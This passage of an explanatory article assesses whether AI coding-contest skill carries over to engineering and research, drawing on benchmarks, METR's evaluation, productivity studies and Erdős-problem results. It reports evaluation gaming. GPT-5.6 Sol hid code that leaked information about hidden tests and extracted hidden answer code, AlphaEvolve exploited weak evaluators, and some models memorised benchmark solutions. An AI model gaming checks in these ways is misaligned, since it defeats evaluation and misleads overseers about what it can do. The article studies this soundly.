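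Some models had also memorized details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of fixes or task descriptions.

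OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers found that 200 of these were broken, while a separate group of engineers found that 249 were. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken.

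A model that solved every sound task would score about 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. It could pass a broken task if the tests accept an incomplete fix, or if it guesses or has memorized a detail that the description omits.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified also make the comparison between Cascade 2 and Qwen less certain. Overly strict tests can fail both models, but if Qwen had seen more of the solutions in training, its lead would partly come from memorization. But Qwen has a similar lead on Terminal-Bench, so these faults probably don't explain the whole difference.

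### How long a software task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

The research organization METR measures software ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev has compared the model that won both AtCoder finals in July to GPT-5.6, so METR's evaluation is the closest available measurement of that model's software engineering ability.

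METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a logistic curve, the same shape as in the Elo formula, relating a model's chance of success to the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. The horizon resembles a Codeforces problem rating, but with difficulty measured in human working time.

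GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

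| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

How METR scores cheating can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its estimated 50% horizon would be shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two.

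METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR, so a few results on long tasks can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks. An estimate of 270 hours is also far longer than any of the tasks, which range from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

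METR's usual method makes the most sense for judging engineering ability, because a company that asks for working software gains nothing from a program that only passes the tests. By that method, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail about half of the software tasks that take an expert around eleven hours. According to Transformer, this puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

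But counting every cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, METR judges that GPT-5.6 Sol isn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

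The AtCoder system might do better than this because it uses extra computation. But although the model behind it had beaten every human finalist at contests, METR's result gives no reason to think a similar model would beat every human engineer. METR's tasks also leave out much of an engineer's job, such as finding out what users want and maintaining the software.

### More code, fewer extra releases

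Workplace studies cover more of the job than benchmarks do. They measure how much AI increases developers' output, which depends on the developers and their company as well as the model.

The early effects of AI coding assistants were small. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) cites studies in which access to one of them, GitHub Copilot, increased the number of merged pull requests by about 6%. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before they merge it.

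*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a much larger effect at a company that had publicly set a target of doubling output. With AI use at its April 2026 level, developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold, and those for bug fixes rose 2.6-fold.

The number of lines changed grew even faster than the number of pull requests, to about 2.2 times its earlier level, and the number of files in each request stayed the same. This suggests that developers did not meet the target simply by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The date of the mandate made a difference of only about 9%. Most of the increase began when each developer started using AI, and output took about nine months to double.

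Some of the growth came from longer hours. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. The increase in bug fixes is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones in AI-written code. In the study, however, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

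Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared AI users with similar developers across three generations of tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

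The effect on finished software was much smaller. Demirer and colleagues report that the same tools that raised commits by 180% raised the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The gap looks even wider when counting lines of code, with Quartz (2026) reporting 741% more lines from the latest tools but only 20% more releases. App stores also received more new apps, but according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

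Demirer's team thinks human work holds back the rest of the process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard formula shows what this implies:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here *Y* is output, and *A* and *H* are AI and human effort, all equal to 1 at the start. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort also rose by the same factor, output would rise by 180%.

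Neither workplace study compared models with different contest ratings, so they can't show directly whether a model with a higher rating makes developers more productive. But if Demirer's team is right, a model that only gets better at writing code to a clear specification would add little to the number of releases. Releases would increase much further only if AI also took over the work that now limits them, or if people did more of that work.

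## Does contest skill predict research ability?

In 1931, when he was 18, Paul Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of *n* positive integers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Mathematicians divide the largest number by 2ⁿ, which gives 8/16 (0.5) for the first set and 7/16 (about 0.44) for the second. Later constructions brought this ratio down to about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed positive number.

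A contest could use a small version of this question, for example by asking for ten such numbers, none above 400. The judge would only have to compare the 1,024 subset sums. Contestants would know that a solution exists, because the setter must have one. Mathematicians who worked on Erdős's question didn't know whether his conjecture was true. It was false, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that the ratio can be as close to zero as desired.

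Researchers also have to choose their questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the key intermediate statements of a proof is often much harder than proving them. At the IOI, contestants can measure their progress by their subtask scores, but a researcher has to judge whether a half-finished idea is worth another month of work. Researchers also have to convince other experts that their results are correct, new and worth knowing.

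### Research problems with an automatic score

Some research problems come with a score, and Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for these (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model changes some of the best programs found so far, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had it write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, much like a program in a heuristic contest.

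AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method uses 64, and a method from 1969, applied twice, uses 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers, and a computer can check it completely by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the definition of the product. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it needs about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million.

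AlphaEvolve searched for methods for 54 combinations of matrix sizes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14, so it fell short for the other two.

A later result shows how people and AI can divide such work. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best proven upper limit on how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices must grow, from roughly *n* to the power 2.371339 to *n* to the power 2.371177. People chose the mathematical approach and designed an optimization algorithm that produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve's refinements to the algorithm produced the rest. Any valid solution to the optimization problem proves an upper limit, so the team could certify its result without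 knowing the best possible one.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. It also exploited gaps in the evaluators. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at selected points, a function that is negative between those points can still score highly. Similarly, an incorrect contest program can pass if the tests are incomplete.

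Hints made a large difference. One task was to choose as few points as possible from a finite grid so that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all chosen. In a grid of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve could at first leave out only about *q* log *q*. After the researchers told it that someone had left out about *q*^1.5, without explaining how, it eventually matched that. For *q* = 10,201, this is roughly eleven times as many points, ignoring constant factors. Contestants always have a hint like this, because they know the setter has solved the problem.

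Georgiev's team concluded that AlphaEvolve works best on results already within reach of current mathematics and is probably unsuitable where progress requires a deep new idea.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that can be scored. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a mathematical discovery by AI must either come with a proof that a computer can confirm or be certified by an expert. Software can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

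The research organization Epoch AI built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, in which AI systems had to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. The conjectures come from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, selected those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

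GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. The table includes all its attempts on the problems Astra solved at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
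| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (subset sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem.

Luck probably doesn't explain why Astra solved two problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, because Astra solved both, problems 74 and 126, in all ten of its attempts. The difference of two problems is small by itself. If the two systems were equally able, both successes would be Astra's about a quarter of the time.

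According to Minaiev, the model that won twice at AtCoder in July was comparable to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's score therefore suggests that a model can beat every human finalist at contests and still solve none of these open problems. A computer could check answers to both the algorithm problems and the Erdős problems, so the lack of a grader can't explain the difference.

The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference in results. Mathematicians had studied most of the 68 math problems for decades without solving them, whereas the contest's problem setters had solved every problem in the algorithm final. The AtCoder system also had extra software that increased its computation, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a $300 limit.

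Having to write the proof in Lean also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematics. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet include. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score zero because it couldn't write the argument in Lean.

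Bloom had picked unusually hard problems, so models of that generation may still be able to contribute to mathematics despite the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes an earlier model that apparently solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. The mathematician Terence Tao said the work revealed a new connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, in which each random step depends only on the current state. He thought this connection could matter well beyond the problem.

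Individual successes don't give a success rate, however. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that failures rarely get reported, and that some problems listed as open turned out to have published solutions. OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026 and acknowledged failing on others, but didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this selective reporting by counting every failure on a fixed list of problems.

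By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Because most of the solutions were produced outside the benchmark, they don't show how often a model would succeed in one $300 attempt. But they show that the low scores from September were not a lasting limit on what AI can solve.

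A Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts have not yet properly digested Astra's five solutions, and that it may take time to tell how much in them is new.

### Two questions without a grader

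Software can't check the answers to many research questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written that paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

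One question was how character traits in language models are organized and how they can be controlled. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from earlier data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team fixed one software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

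The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the starting ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents' judgment failed later, when experiments went badly. The agent working on changed data tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

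Feedback didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the agents only added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. In a contest, adding a caveat doesn't raise the score of a program that fails half the subtasks, so an AI system that learns from the judge has a reason to change its method.

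The team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas. The team again found weak experiments and no new contribution. The comparison with the July contest therefore also holds for open-ended work, though only for one question.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods, and Kirgis's core team discloses that some of its members already doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. These biases could affect a close decision, but the papers scored far below the level needed for acceptance. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and it hadn't tested Astra.

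### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI reported a more favorable internal result. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

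The evidence comes from OpenAI's own records of its researchers' work with AI agents. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is much shorter than the several days in the definition. People still chose what to work on and which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

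OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 100 tasks include 50 successes, 20 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%. This matters for research because the least certain outcomes may come from the most open-ended tasks.

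OpenAI's claim and Kirgis's findings can both be true, because an agent can be useful to someone who defines the task and steps in when it goes wrong, yet fail when it has to run the whole project. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### Is contest skill a first step, or a special case?

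One view is that research requires the kind of reasoning that contests test, along with other skills, and that AI systems acquire this reasoning first. A proof, like a contest solution, is a long argument in which one wrong step can ruin the result. This would explain why OpenAI's systems won contest finals in July and solved a series of famous open problems within the next three months. It also fits Kirgis's agents, which had reasonable ideas and strong engineering skills but lacked the judgment to run a project.

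The order of events doesn't fully support this view, because at least some research results didn't require a system that could beat the best contestants. AlphaEvolve was already improving on published mathematics in May 2025, before OpenAI's system finished second at AtCoder and well before any AI system won there. AlphaEvolve had a score to improve and made many attempts.

The other view is that contests include only problems a computer can grade, and AI systems improve fastest on those problems. Developers can automatically reward a model for every correct program, and a system can try thousands of programs and keep the best. This explains AlphaEvolve's early success, and why Astra could solve open problems with a proof checker while other agents failed at questions without one. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the Erdős problems, since Lean would have accepted any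 correct proof. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify which of many unfinished ideas will lead to one.

Contest skill therefore seems a better guide to research with a clear question and a checkable answer than to research as a whole. Even for that kind of research, it doesn't show how hard a problem a system can solve. For open-ended work, there is too little evidence to tell whether better reasoning will lead to good judgment or whether judgment needs a different kind of training. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more unpublished papers. If those models start to produce acceptable papers without training on open-ended research, that would support the view that contest reasoning is a first step toward research ability.

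Developers might also find a way to grade research automatically, and a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study rejected nearly every draft, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.
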